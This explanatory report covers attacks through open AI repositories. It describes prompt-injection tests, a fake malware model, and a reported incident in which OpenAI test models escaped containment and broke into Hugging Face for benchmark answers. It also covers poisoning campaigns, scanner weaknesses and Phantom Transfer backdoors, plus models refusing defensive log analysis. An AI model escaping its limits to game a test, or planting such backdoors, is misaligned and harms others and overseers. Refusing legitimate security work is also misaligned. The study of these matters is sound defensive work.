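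Most of the attacks failed when Nakibly and Babo replayed all 43 against five recent models, using simulated tools that could do no damage. Four models never followed the hidden instructions. The smallest, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, followed them fully or partly in eight cases. Cheap models like this are a natural choice for sorting every new bug report, so some of the attacks could still work in practice. As of November 10, 2026, 34 of the 43 were still online with the hidden text intact.

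### What a pattern search cannot find

These surveys all look for something visible in a file, such as a dangerous function or an instruction to an agent. The feed seller's 300 bad answers and the model trained on them contain nothing like that, so these methods would miss both even if applied to every file on the hub.

Protect AI's database uses the category "backdoor" for hidden changes to a model's architecture (the design of its calculations). None of the 289 models that Nguyen and colleagues examined fell into this category. The researchers state that the scanner does not cover data poisoning, so a reader who saw "no backdoors found" in such a database would learn nothing about backdoors introduced through training.

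None of the four 2026 surveys examined datasets for poisoned examples. This would be much harder than searching for code, because a surveyor would have to know which answers were wrong or guess which brand or phrase was the trigger. Testing models is hard for the same reason. Someone could test a random sample of models with a thousand likely triggers, but a clean result would rule out only those triggers. So there is no sound estimate of how many public models or datasets carry a learned backdoor.

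## Reported attacks and poisoning campaigns

The best-documented attacks through open repositories are a theft and a break-in, and neither required anyone to train a model on bad data. Others, including propagandists and opponents of AI, try to poison training data, but they mostly work on the open web, where their effect is much harder to establish.

### A fake OpenAI release

In May 2026 someone uploaded an imitation of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model to the Hugging Face Hub under the name Open-OSS/privacy-filter. The security company HiddenLayer found it on May 7. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), the uploader had copied OpenAI's model card almost word for word, including the link to OpenAI's documentation. The one real difference was an instruction to download the repository and run a file from it.

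Running the script on a Windows computer infected the computer. The script appeared to load a model, with an invented dataset and fake training output, while it fetched a command from a public text-sharing site. That command led to a program that stole saved passwords, browser cookies, Discord accounts and cryptocurrency wallets, and took screenshots. On Linux and macOS, the attack failed without any message. Because the command was on another site, the attacker could change what it did without leaving a record in the repository's history.

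The attack did not involve the weights, so storing them in a safe format would not have helped. The victims knowingly ran a program, following the instructions on the page.

The repository reached first place on the Hub's trending list in under 18 hours, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes. HiddenLayer thinks the figures were almost certainly inflated, and its evidence on the likes is strong. Of the 667 accounts that liked it, 504 had names made of a first name, a last name and three digits, 153 had names made of an adjective, a noun and four digits, and ten fit neither pattern.

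HiddenLayer gives no such breakdown for the downloads. But the repository, from an account with no reputation, recorded 244,000 downloads in 18 hours, or nearly four per second, and someone who fakes likes would probably fake downloads too. The download count is therefore almost useless for estimating the number of victims, and HiddenLayer does not estimate how many computers the program infected.

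Some of the suspicious accounts also followed a user called anthfu, who had uploaded six repositories on April 24. These contained nearly the same script, which fetched its command from the same address. Several had names like those hobbyists give to compact or merged versions of well-known models. HiddenLayer also traced part of the attacker's infrastructure to an earlier campaign on npm, the JavaScript registry, and says the two may be linked.

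Hugging Face removed the fake after HiddenLayer reported it. HiddenLayer advised anyone who had run the files on Windows to wipe the computer and replace every password stored on it. Most of the models flagged in JFrog's 2024 survey could have been researchers' demonstrations, but the fake collected strangers' wallets and sent them to a server, which a demonstration would not require.

### A test that became an intrusion

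On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face announced that an intruder had entered part of its production systems. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder got in with a malicious dataset that ran code on one of the company's machines when the machine processed it. Poisoned datasets usually harm the people who train on them, but this one harmed the hub itself without anyone having to download it.

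Hugging Face said an autonomous AI agent had carried out the whole intrusion, and said it did not know which model the agent used. Five days later OpenAI (2026) said the models were its own. It had been testing them on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well models exploit software flaws, and had deliberately reduced their tendency to refuse such work. OpenAI had not given the models direct internet access, but they gained it, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the benchmark's solutions, and broke in to look for them.

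The models included GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released that month, and a more capable internal prototype. OpenAI said it had never intended to release the prototype and had since deactivated it. OpenAI had already reported that the prototype left its test environment on other occasions, though without entering another company's systems (Kahn and Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out*).

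Hugging Face saw no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or apps. It also checked the software it distributes and found it clean. The intruder gained access to some internal datasets and several credentials, so the company advised users to replace their access tokens and review recent activity on their accounts.

*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, a blog post, summarizes the longer reconstruction that Hugging Face published on July 27. The agents had accessed five customers' datasets, whose names and files suggested a connection with the benchmark. They had also reached an internal database and a small number of the company's source-code repositories, and had gained write access. Hugging Face found no unauthorized changes in any software it shipped.

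The blog post warns against reading too much into these findings. Hugging Face said it found no altered software, not that the agents had been unable to alter it, and its conclusions about the database cover only the machines it examined. Outside forensic specialists supported the investigation, which makes the findings more credible than if the company had investigated alone.

The two companies' accounts differ slightly. OpenAI wrote that the models had obtained test solutions from Hugging Face's production database. Hugging Face at first described the five datasets similarly, but on July 30 said only that they appeared to be connected with the benchmark.

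It is also unclear how quickly OpenAI noticed the intrusion. OpenAI said its security team discovered the unusual activity internally, and that Hugging Face was already containing the intrusion when the two companies made contact. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's staff began to see signs of the intrusion only on the weekend of July 18, after Hugging Face's announcement and five days after the attack ended. OpenAI published its findings on August 26.

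Between July 9 and July 13, the agents took about 17,600 actions, most of which failed. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's reconstruction, noticed that whenever the agent issued a destructive command to the company's cloud service, it used an option that only simulates the result. This fits OpenAI's explanation that the models were trying to get the answers to a test, not to cause damage. Hugging Face still had to rebuild machines and replace credentials.

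Hugging Face first used Anthropic's models to analyze the attack logs, but they refused much of the work because of safety restrictions. It then turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which it could run on its own servers.

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, told Kahn and Forlini that he expects more such incidents. The blog post implies, however, that one unusual test with reduced safeguards cannot show how often they will happen. OpenAI has found a few other cases in which its models used exposed credentials to enter accounts on other services, but it reports none as serious as this one.

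OpenAI had designed a contained test, but it became a live test on a company that had not agreed to it. Hugging Face's report to law enforcement therefore raises questions of criminal liability.

### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of websites that spread pro-Russian content in many languages. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), written for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, treats the network as a case of data poisoning by a state-linked actor. The network has placed material in open knowledge sources, including several language editions of Wikipedia. Hershkovitz argues that developers might collect this material from those sources as training data, or a chatbot might find it there while searching the web.

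False claims that enter the training data can influence a model's answers even when it does not search, and removing the web page later will not help. If a chatbot instead finds the claims through a search, the model is unchanged, and the chatbot's operator can block the websites at once. Testers often cannot tell which of these happened just by asking the chatbot questions.

The best-known evidence that the Pravda network influences chatbots comes from NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. In March 2025 it reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated the network's false claims in about a third of its tests. Later that year, Maxim Alyukov and colleagues reported in Harvard's *Misinformation Review* that only about 5% of the chatbot answers they collected repeated Russian disinformation. About 8% referred to Pravda websites, mostly with a warning that the source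 was disputed or unverified.

NewsGuard asked about false claims it already knew the network was promoting, and some of its questions assumed the claims were true, which would tend to raise its figure. Alyukov and colleagues used fewer questions and chatbots. They thought the references came from gaps in the available information. When hardly any reliable source has covered a narrow subject, a search may return the network's pages.

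That explanation fits search better than training. It would also mean that the network can influence an answer without changing any model. Hershkovitz says only that the material may reach training data, and neither of the 2025 studies shows that it has.

### Poison Fountain

Poison Fountain, a project that openly aims to damage AI systems, drew press attention in January 2026, a few weeks after its service first appeared. Its website, as quoted by Futurism, endorses the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's warning that machine intelligence threatens humanity and adds, "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems." A person involved told *The Register*, a technology news site, that the members work for major American AI companies, but no other source has confirmed this.

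The method relies on owners of ordinary websites, who hide links to the service in their pages or set up their sites to forward it requests from AI companies' crawlers (programs that collect web pages automatically). For each request, the service generates new technical text or code that looks normal but is meant to contain mistakes.

The person involved called the service a weapon and argued that regulation cannot stop a technology that has already spread worldwide. Whether such a protest can be justified is a separate question from whether it works.

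SC Media's *Poison Fountain initiative aims to disrupt AI training data* notes that the project took inspiration from research showing how little poison an attack needs. The 250-document result supports the project less than it may seem to, because that backdoor relied on a keyword that no clean document contained. Poison Fountain uses no trigger, and its pages contain mistakes about common programming tools and everyday facts. A model will usually train on many correct examples of the same things. If the correct examples counteract the mistakes, the project would need far more than a few hundred pages.

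### How much poison gets through

*Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence about Poison Fountain's output. The team collected 2,000 responses from the service in August, and three members checked a sample of 322 by hand for invented programming functions, misused real ones, false statements and broken logic.

The researchers found at least one such defect in 219 of the 322 documents, or 68%. One program had two branches swapped, so it wrote out a value only when there was none. One sports report was fluent and plausible but named a nonexistent baseball team, the Fort Worth Astros. The researchers found nothing wrong with the other 103 documents, so anyone who trained on those would have received harmless data.

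Next they rebuilt the published filters used to clean web text for three public pretraining datasets, FineWeb, C4 and DCLM-baseline. They ran Poison Fountain's output through these filters and compared it with real pages.

| Text | Kept by FineWeb's filters | Kept by C4's | Kept by DCLM-baseline's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Unfiltered web pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
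| Real technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |

Two of the three pipelines kept a larger share of the poisoned text than of ordinary web pages, partly because the filters discard non-English text and only 28.1% of the ordinary pages were in English. Most of the rejected Poison Fountain text failed a rule that requires most words to contain a letter. Real documentation, which is full of numbers and symbols, failed the same rule even more often. The filters removed text because of its format and did not check whether it was true.

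Code passed filtering more easily. In the researchers' test, the filters behind StarCoder2, an open model for programming, kept 93.6% of the Poison Fountain code and 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. Filtering barely reduced the share of defective programs in the poisoned code, which was 66.5% in the hand-checked sample before filtering and 65.2% after.

StarCoder2's developers, however, took their code from public repositories, not web pages. Poisoned programs would reach a model trained that way only if somebody uploaded them to a site like GitHub. A tool called Slopinator already automates this by putting the programs into repositories and publishing them. Zhang and colleagues did not test it because that would have meant creating accounts and uploading public repositories. They therefore measured what the filters would keep if such code were in public repositories, not how much of it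 is already there.

They also looked for poison that had already spread to Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive of web pages that many developers use for pretraining. Between January and June 2026, it stored 14 different documents from Poison Fountain, ten of them code and four text. It also stored documents from two tarpits, which are websites that trap crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages. A demonstration of a tool called Nepenthes produced 495 of these documents, and a blogger's homemade tarpit produced 55.

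The tools' developers run all three of these sites. The researchers also found an independent website that used Poison Fountain, but Common Crawl had no record of it. Fourteen documents is very few, but AI companies may have collected more, since they run their own crawlers and do not publish what those crawlers store.

Zhang and colleagues searched two of the monthly crawls in the released FineWeb dataset, more than 443 million documents, and found a single page from the maze generated by Nepenthes, an anti-AI tool. The page's timestamp matched the archived copy to the second. This shows that the output of such tools can end up in a real pretraining dataset, but a single page of rambling text is unlikely to affect any model trained on it. Poison Fountain is too new to appear in FineWeb, whose released crawls end in June 2025.

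### Who takes part

Zhang and colleagues also measured how often people discuss such tools. They collected 931,640 posts written in 25 Reddit communities between November 2022 and June 2026, and used a language model to identify 3,312 that described some action against AI. Only 151 of these (4.6%) concerned data poisoning, not counting tools that alter images. The true share is probably lower, because the search began with the names of known tools and missed most actions that don't involve a tool, such as opting out of training.

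The community devoted to Poison Fountain depends heavily on the service's developer, who wrote more than half of its posts and almost a quarter of its comments, and announced 11 new versions between February and June. Claims that the poison works appeared in 39.5% of the discussion threads, and doubts about this in 16.3%.

The study also found that 30.0% of posts were toxic (rude or disrespectful enough to drive people away) in communities set up to support, oppose or argue about AI, compared with 4.4% in general AI communities. But within any one community, people who wrote about taking action were less likely than others to post abuse. Many of them were just exchanging information about a tool.

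### Tools for artists

The most popular tool in the Reddit discussions was Nightshade, which was older than Poison Fountain and had a narrower purpose. Researchers at the University of Chicago released it in January 2024. It changes the pixels of a picture so slightly that a person sees little difference, but a model that trains on enough such pictures learns to connect a word with the wrong kind of image. In the researchers' experiments, fewer than 100 altered pictures spoiled the results for one prompt in Stable Diffusion XL, an image generator. People downloaded Nightshade 250,000 times in its first five days.

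Later research has been less encouraging for artists. Zhang and colleagues cite studies in which protections of this kind weakened when developers adapted their training or enlarged the pictures with ordinary software beforehand. These studies cover protective changes to images in general, so they are better evidence against the approach than against Nightshade in particular. The underlying difficulty is that once someone has copied a picture, the artist cannot improve its protection, and developers can spend years trying new ways to remove it.

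Some users have reached the same conclusion. In communities that support AI or include both supporters and opponents, the researchers found 31 posts about removing, bypassing or training on protected images. Fourteen of them reported a removal tool, code for one, or a training test in which the protection failed. These are anecdotes, and people whose attempts did not work may have been less likely to post.

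### Poison in code that still works

Programmers who publish their code face a similar problem when they want people to use it but do not want companies to train models on it. *Train in Vain* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents FunPoison, a method that tries to solve this without spoiling the code for human readers. It adds short fragments to some of the programs in a collection. The fragments run with the rest of the code but do not change what the program does.

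The previous method, CoProtector, made four kinds of change to programs, and three of them left almost none able to compile. It also worked only if the owner poisoned the entire collection, because a model fine-tuned on a partly poisoned collection still improved.

Xiao and colleagues poisoned 10% of a collection of 100,000 Java functions by inserting code fragments. Every altered program still compiled and worked. Models fine-tuned on the collection gained little or nothing on a code-writing test. The researchers repeated the experiment with the same fragments placed in branches that never run, and concluded that the effect depends on the fragments being in code that runs. They tested models of 1 to 7 billion parameters, much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

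FunPoison has a more limited aim than Poison Fountain. Its creators count it as a success if training on the collection does not meaningfully improve the original model, so a developer who ignores the owner's wishes wastes time and computing power. It does not require secrecy. The researchers assume that the developer may know the owner has used FunPoison and may write software to find and remove the fragments. An owner could therefore say on the dataset's page that the code is poisoned, and give a clean copy to anyone with permission to train on it.

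An open label of this kind would make the dataset on a hub a declared sample. The label would warn a developer who reads the page, such as the one in the farm example, but not a program that collects datasets in bulk.

### Effects on commercial models

None of the poisoning campaigns has produced a measured change in a commercial model through its training data. Zhang and colleagues did not train a model on Poison Fountain's output. The Nightshade and FunPoison experiments used models that the researchers trained or fine-tuned themselves, and the chatbot tests on the Pravda network could not separate the effects of training data from those of web search.

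Hershkovitz concludes that data poisoning is no longer hypothetical, but some of his four main cases support this better than others. In one, the work on Wikipedia and the image dataset LAION, Carlini and colleagues made no malicious edits and served no altered pictures. Another is a 2018 research study of a model that helps doctors choose doses of the blood thinner warfarin. A third is the Pravda network.

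Only the fourth case, Microsoft's Tay, shows a company's product visibly changing. Microsoft released Tay in 2016 as a chatbot that learned from its conversations with the public. Users quickly taught it to post offensive messages, and Microsoft withdrew it within a day. A company that trains on files from the web or a hub, rather than directly on live conversations, can inspect the data first.

Outsiders would struggle to measure a smaller effect because they would need to compare versions of a commercial model trained with and without the suspected poison, and only the company could make those. If Poison Fountain had made a coding assistant slightly worse, its users could not distinguish the damage from any other flaw in its training. The lack of a measured effect is therefore fairly good evidence against a dramatic failure, but weak evidence against small ones.

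## Checking files and datasets before use

A developer can check a download before opening it or training on it. File checks look mainly for code that runs when the file is loaded, and they catch much of it. Checks on training data are less reliable, because a poisoned answer can look like any other answer.

### How a pickle file runs code

Python programs use the pickle format to save an object, such as a trained model, and rebuild it later. A pickle file contains a list of instructions that Python carries out as it loads the file. Most of them only rebuild simple data such as numbers and lists, but complicated objects also need two more powerful kinds of instruction. One fetches a function by name from the software installed on the computer, and the other calls that function with values from the file. Model files normally use these instructions to reassemble blocks of weights, but an attacker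 can use them to fetch a function that runs system commands and give it a command, which Python will run before the user runs the model.

A pickle file can refer to functions only by name, so a scanner can look for those names. Hugging Face's scanner reads the file's instructions without running them, lists what the file would import, and displays the list beside the file with suspicious names highlighted. Hugging Face warns that the scan is not foolproof and that it maintains its lists of safe and unsafe names on a best-effort basis.

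Developers can also use a restricted loader, such as PyTorch's weights-only mode, which blocks any function outside a short approved list. This is safer than a scan because no unapproved function runs, but some harmless models need unapproved functions. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a trial in which PickleBall, another restricted loader, failed to load 51 of 252 harmless models.

### How well scanners tell attacks from honest models

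Pickle is still common. Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created in the year to June 2026 and found pickle-based files in 929 (9.3%), including some from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM. Hugging Face had scanned 8,859 of these files and labeled 5,840 "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe".

The researchers inspected the 21 "unsafe" files by hand and found nothing malicious. Most were fine-tuned versions of the object detector YOLO, which uses a general-purpose Python function that attackers also use. Scanners flag YOLO11 itself for the same reason, but Qin and colleagues found that it uses the function only to fetch a part of the detector.

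They then tested three existing scanners and their own, DITTO, on 959 harmless files and 92 malicious ones.

| Scanner | What it relies on | Files it could read | False alarms | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | A list of dangerous functions | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% |
| PickleScan (used by Hugging Face) | Lists of dangerous and approved functions | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% |
| Fickling | A list of approved functions | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% |
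| DITTO | A language model's judgment of how the file uses each function | 100% | 0.7% | 0% |

The last two columns count only the files that each scanner could read. PickleScan's 0% therefore excludes seven malicious files that none of the three existing scanners could read because of how they were packaged.

DITTO finds a file's instructions by using the same loading software a victim would use, so unusual packaging does not hide them. It steps through the instructions, records each risky call instead of running it, and gives the relevant part of that record to a language model, which classifies the calls as rebuilding a neural network or doing something else. This takes about four seconds per file, compared with a fifth of a second for the other scanners.

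DITTO's results depend on which language model does the judging. The figures in the table come from a DeepSeek model. With Google's Gemini-3.1-flash-lite, DITTO made no mistakes. With OpenAI's GPT-4.1-nano, it missed 24 of the 92 attacks, all of them harmless demonstrations, such as printing a message. JFrog's survey ran into the same disagreement over whether a demonstration counts as an attack. An attacker could also write text into the file to mislead the judge. In a preliminary test, the researchers added a note claiming that the operations were routine. The note did not mislead DITTO, but a more careful attacker might succeed.

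False alarms matter because real attacks are rare. At their error rates, PickleScan would give about 2,700 false warnings among the 9,544 pickle files in the popular repositories, and DITTO would give about 67. A user who sees warnings on more than a quarter of pickle files will probably learn to ignore them.

### The scans Hugging Face runs

Hugging Face's malware scanner covers both models and datasets. A file without a badge has not necessarily passed, because its scan may be pending or may have failed. Hugging Face also runs the pickle check and a scan for passwords and keys published by accident.

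Hugging Face also shows scan results from outside companies. Guardian, a scanner from Protect AI, looks for exploits in pickle and other model formats. Hugging Face describes it as covering public repositories, so it may not scan a test file that a researcher uploads privately. JFrog's scanner analyzes any code it finds in a model file to check whether it is malicious, because Hugging Face has observed that such code is often harmless. Since October 2025, users browsing models and datasets have seen results from VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware (VirusTotal, 2025).

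These scans search datasets for harmful programs but don't check whether a dataset's answers are true. Some datasets do contain harmful programs, and after the July 2026 intrusion Hugging Face closed the two routes by which a dataset had run code on its machines.

In *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) tested the scanners on Hugging Face's live site with the company's permission. They had found six flaws in Keras and Skops, two Python libraries that advertise safer ways to load models. They uploaded a file exploiting each flaw, along with several ordinary Keras models for comparison.

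Hugging Face labeled three of the six malicious files "Unsafe". One never received a final label because a scanner stayed stuck in its queue. The other two, both in the Skops format, were labeled "Safe". No scanner on the site supported that format, but one reported "No issue" without really checking. The site also labeled two harmless Keras models "Unsafe" because they contained a type of layer that can hold custom code.

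The site shows the most severe verdict from any scanner. This helped with one attack that only Protect AI detected, but it also means that one scanner's false alarm is enough to flag a file. The developers of Keras and Skops have since fixed all six flaws, and the scanners may have improved too. The more lasting problem is the word "Safe" on a file that no scanner has examined, which probably influences users. The researchers surveyed 53 people with experience of sharing or loading models, and 39 said they would feel more comfortable loading a model from a hub such as Hugging Face.

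### What safetensors removes

Safetensors files avoid the scanning problem because they contain no instructions for a program to carry out. A file has a header that describes each block of numbers, followed by the numbers themselves. The header can be at most 100 megabytes, which stops a malformed file from exhausting the computer's memory, as PyTorch's *Safetensors* explains. Safetensors is now the default format on the Hub, according to Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026).

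Hugging Face, EleutherAI and Stability AI arranged an outside audit of safetensors before making it the default. Two consultants from the security company Trail of Bits reviewed the code from March 20 to 24, 2023, according to the company's *EleutherAI Security Assessment* (2023). EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* reports that they found no critical flaw that would let a file run code, but did find some imprecision in the format's specification. The audit was short and the software has changed since, so the format's simplicity is a better reason for confidence.

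The protection covers only the weights file. If a model also needs Python code from its repository and the user allows it to run, that code has all the user's privileges, as Siddiq and colleagues explain. The format also doesn't affect what a model has learned, as the credential-stealing adapter showed.

### Versions, hashes and signatures

Some checks establish where a file came from and whether it has changed. The simplest is to pin a version. The Hub gives every saved change its own identifier, which a developer can use to make her software download the same version each time. Without pinning, a change upstream can enter her training data unnoticed. Cesarano and Monperrus give the example of a web-crawling service that changes its rules for removing duplicates. Pinning protects her from later tampering, but if the version she chose was already poisoned, she will keep downloading the poisoned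 data.

A cryptographic hash does a similar job for a file from any source. SHA-256, a widely used method, turns the word "hello" into a string of 64 characters that begins 2cf24dba. Capitalizing the first letter gives a string that begins 185f8db3 and has no visible connection to the first. Suppose the company with the farm-advice app tests a model in March and records the file's hash. In May someone takes over the uploader's account and swaps in an altered model with the same name and size. When the company's software downloads the file again, it calculates a hash that doesn't match the recorded one and does not load the file.

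The hash check works because the company kept its own record of the hash instead of relying on the uploader's page. A hash can't connect the hobbyist's compact model to the original, because quantizing changes the stored numbers and therefore the hash. The company would have to trust the hobbyist or quantize the original itself.

Digital signatures connect a file to a publisher. The publisher creates two matching keys, keeps one private and makes the other public. Software uses the private key and the file's hash to produce the signature, and anyone with the public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly that file. On the Hub, users can sign the changes they make to a repository.

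Hugging Face states that a signature guarantees a file's origin but not its safety. The feed seller could sign his dataset with a valid key, and the developer who unknowingly trained on it could honestly sign her model. Someone who steals a key can also produce valid signatures until the owner finds out. A signature provides a name, which is useful only to someone who has a reason to trust or distrust it. If OpenAI had signed its Privacy Filter model, users who looked for its signature could have spotted the fake release.

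### Ordinary ways to filter a dataset

None of these checks examines the content of training data. Developers have several methods for that. The first is removing duplicates, which limits what an attacker can gain by uploading the same text many times but has no effect on 300 differently worded answers about mineral feed.

In a second method, the developer compares how often each word appears in the dataset with how often it appears in text she trusts, then inspects or deletes rows containing suspiciously common words. This could work on the feed seller's data because the brand name appears in at least 300 of 40,000 rows and would hardly appear in a general collection of veterinary questions. She would also find innocent product names and have to read some of those rows, but she would not need to know in advance what to look for.

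Someone checking a dataset could have a language model judge each row and remove the suspicious ones. Or they could have the model reword every answer, hoping to keep the meaning and destroy any hidden pattern.

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) first tried word counts and a language-model judge on known attacks. When the trigger was a conspicuous made-up word, each method removed every poisoned row. The word count removed no clean rows, and the judge removed 6% of them. The word count caught none of the poisoned rows in a subtler dataset built around Israeli dishes, but a judge given a description of the attack removed all of them. In another trial, a judge given the code hidden in 1,035 multiple-choice answers removed all of those answers and kept all 1,035 ordinary ones.

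### Phantom Transfer

The same researchers then presented Phantom Transfer, an attack that these methods did not stop. It aims to make a model favor a particular person, country or religion by fine-tuning it on data that never mentions that subject. The researchers worry about "secret loyalties", their term for AI systems that covertly serve someone's interests.

The attack builds on subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and colleagues described in 2025. They had a model that preferred owls generate number sequences, and a second model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. The effect almost disappeared when the two models came from different families, so it looked impractical for attackers.

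Draganov and colleagues used ordinary text in place of numbers. They had a "teacher" model write short answers to Alpaca, a public set of 52,000 instructions, while secretly favoring the target. They then deleted every answer in which a word search or a language model could find a trace of the target. The remaining data looked like examples for teaching brevity. For instance, the answer to a question about what an API is was "A software intermediary."

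They fine-tuned other models on this data and asked each one about 50 questions of the form "Name your favorite ...". Models fine-tuned on the poisoned data often named the target, even when the teacher was Google's Gemma 3 and the student was OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Models fine-tuned on short answers from an unbiased teacher almost never did.

The researchers count 11 defenses, including a control that deletes 10% of the rows at random. They tested the word count and the judge in two versions. The basic version assumes a developer who suspects poisoning but knows nothing about the attack, while the "oracle" version uses knowledge no real developer would have. The oracle word count compared the data with a clean dataset from the same teacher, and the oracle judge received the target, the method, the teacher's name and examples. Another defense had a language model reword every answer.

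Four more converted each row into a list of numbers representing its meaning and looked for clusters or outliers. The last was a small classifier that the researchers trained on real examples of the poison for all four targets.

The table shows how often GPT-4.1 Mini named the target after training on what each defense left.

| Defense | Catholicism | Ronald Reagan | Stalin | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
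| Random deletion of 10% (control) | 66% | 78% | 59% | 36% |
| Word count, basic | 72% | 84% | 59% | 36% |
| Word count, oracle | 68% | 84% | 57% | 34% |
| Language-model judge, basic | 74% | 62% | 47% | 34% |
| Language-model judge, oracle | 46% | 68% | 55% | 32% |
| Rewording every answer | 32% | 24% | 22% | 52% |
| Four searches for clusters or outliers (lowest to highest) | 50–72% | 64–82% | 49–76% | 30–36% |
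| Classifier trained on the poison | 34% | 56% | 0% | 36% |

The filters removed few of the poisoned rows. The basic word count deleted 4% to 5% of them, and the oracle version deleted about the same. The basic judge deleted 0.1% to 1.2%, and the oracle judge 1.4% to 5.8%. On clean data, the basic word count deleted 3.6% of rows and the basic judge 7.8%, so neither was effective at detecting poison.

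The paper describes the reductions from the oracle judge and from rewording as marginal, which seems too dismissive of rewording. Averaged over the four targets, rewording cut the effect on GPT-4.1 Mini from 60% to 33%, and on the larger GPT-4.1 from 57% to 39%. Each figure in the table rests on about 50 questions, so differences of ten points or so could be chance, but these drops in the averages are less likely to be. Rewording weakened the attack considerably but still left an obvious preference.

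### Why removing suspicious rows can fail

A filter can identify a poisoned row only if something in that row distinguishes it from clean data. In Phantom Transfer, each poisoned row seems to carry only a weak signal. A classifier trained on real examples to sort rows into five groups, one clean and four poisoned, was right about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. These signals presumably add up over thousands of rows, so the student model learns something that nobody could demonstrate from any single row.

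The oracle judge deleted a few rows with British vocabulary from the pro-British dataset. One listed "bin liners" among the things people forget to buy for a party, and another consoled a friend with "Oh, love, how dreadful." Rewording replaced "bin liners" with "trash bags". Deleting these rows leaves tens of thousands of others that may also favor Britain, but less obviously.

The design of the experiment also put the judge at a disadvantage. The researchers used GPT-5.1-mini both to clean the data before releasing it and as the defender's judge, so it is not surprising that the judge found little. A real attacker could do the same with any publicly available model, but a defender with a better model than the attacker's might do better.

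Nobody knows exactly which features of the text carry the preference. Draganov and colleagues suggest that different models learn similar associations between writing styles and subjects during pretraining, which would explain how the effect crosses from one company's model to another's. Answers to open-ended requests, such as for a story, transmitted the preference much better than answers to questions with one right answer. In a separate experiment, they made a teacher express the preference by adjusting its internal calculations, and left the openly favorable text in the data. Students trained on that data picked up the preference less strongly, which the researchers found confusing. If this result holds up, praise of the target may be the wrong thing to filter for.

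The attack can also include a backdoor. The researchers made a 50,000-row dataset, half of it poisoned, that taught models to favor Catholicism when a question mentioned Ronald Reagan. The backdoor survived both the oracle judge and rewording, and it was harder to detect in audits of the finished model than the version without a backdoor.

### How far the result reaches

In the main experiments of Phantom Transfer, every row of the training data was poisoned. The share of poisoned rows matters more than their number, as a mixture of 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean rows worked as well as one of 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean. Souly and colleagues found that the number mattered more, but their backdoors depended on triggers that never appear in clean text. In Phantom Transfer, every clean answer is an example of normal writing, which may counteract the slight slant in the poisoned answers.

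Phantom Transfer is a poor way to attack pretraining because one uploader's text is a tiny fraction of the training data. It is a more plausible threat to fine-tuning, where one dataset may be all the data used. Mixing in data from other sources should weaken the effect.

The attack's strength also varied unpredictably. The same kind of pro-Reagan data made Alibaba's Qwen3-14B name Reagan 96% of the time and Google's Gemma-4-12B only 6%. GPT-4.1 could not produce an effective pro-Stalin dataset, perhaps because it would not fully adopt the attitude. The researchers tested only short answers and expressions of preference, so the results do not show that such data could teach a model to write insecure code. They also did not formally test whether people would notice anything in the data.

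Draganov and colleagues recommend combining provenance checks, comparisons of whole datasets and audits of the finished model. They also point to research on identifying which concepts a dataset would encourage in a model. For a small firm, a cheaper precaution may be to keep a stranger's questions and have a model it trusts write new answers. This goes further than rewording the stranger's answers, because the new ones are not based on them. It would also remove the feed seller's 300 bad answers, but the firm would lose any real knowledge the volunteer had about sick cows.

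## Searching a finished model for a backdoor

Suppose the company with the farm-advice app can no longer get the dataset and hires an auditor to examine the model itself. She has the weights, so she can run the model as often as she likes and inspect every parameter. She does not know what text the model was trained on, whether anyone planted a backdoor or, if someone did, what triggers it and what it does.

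She cannot try every possible trigger. Language models have vocabularies of 32,000 tokens or more, which gives at least 3 × 10²² sequences of five tokens. She would also have to recognize the bad behavior, which in this case would be a calm sentence about a sick cow. Researchers have therefore looked for traces that a backdoor leaves in the model.

### Making the model repeat its training data

One such trace is memorized text. In *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft found that backdoored models tend to memorize the poisoned examples they trained on, and they built a scanner that relies on this.

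The scanner first gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message. The model then generates a message, which often resembles an example from its fine-tuning. The scanner does this with 510 different settings for how the model picks each word. In a trial on 12 backdoored copies of Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, the training examples that the outputs matched most often all contained the trigger. The copies also reproduced poisoned examples more exactly than clean ones, probably because the poisoned examples all had the same trigger and reply.

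Next, the scanner looks for strings that recur in the 510 outputs, using a technique from biology for finding repeated patterns in DNA. It groups outputs that share short runs of characters and takes the largest group. It keeps the fragments that appear in at least a third of that group and joins overlapping ones into longer strings.

The scanner then cuts these strings into candidates of two, five or ten tokens, puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts, and measures its effect on the model in three ways:

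- **Attention** is the mechanism that determines how much each token draws on the tokens before it. In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens draw mainly on one another, and the rest of the prompt nearly ignores them.
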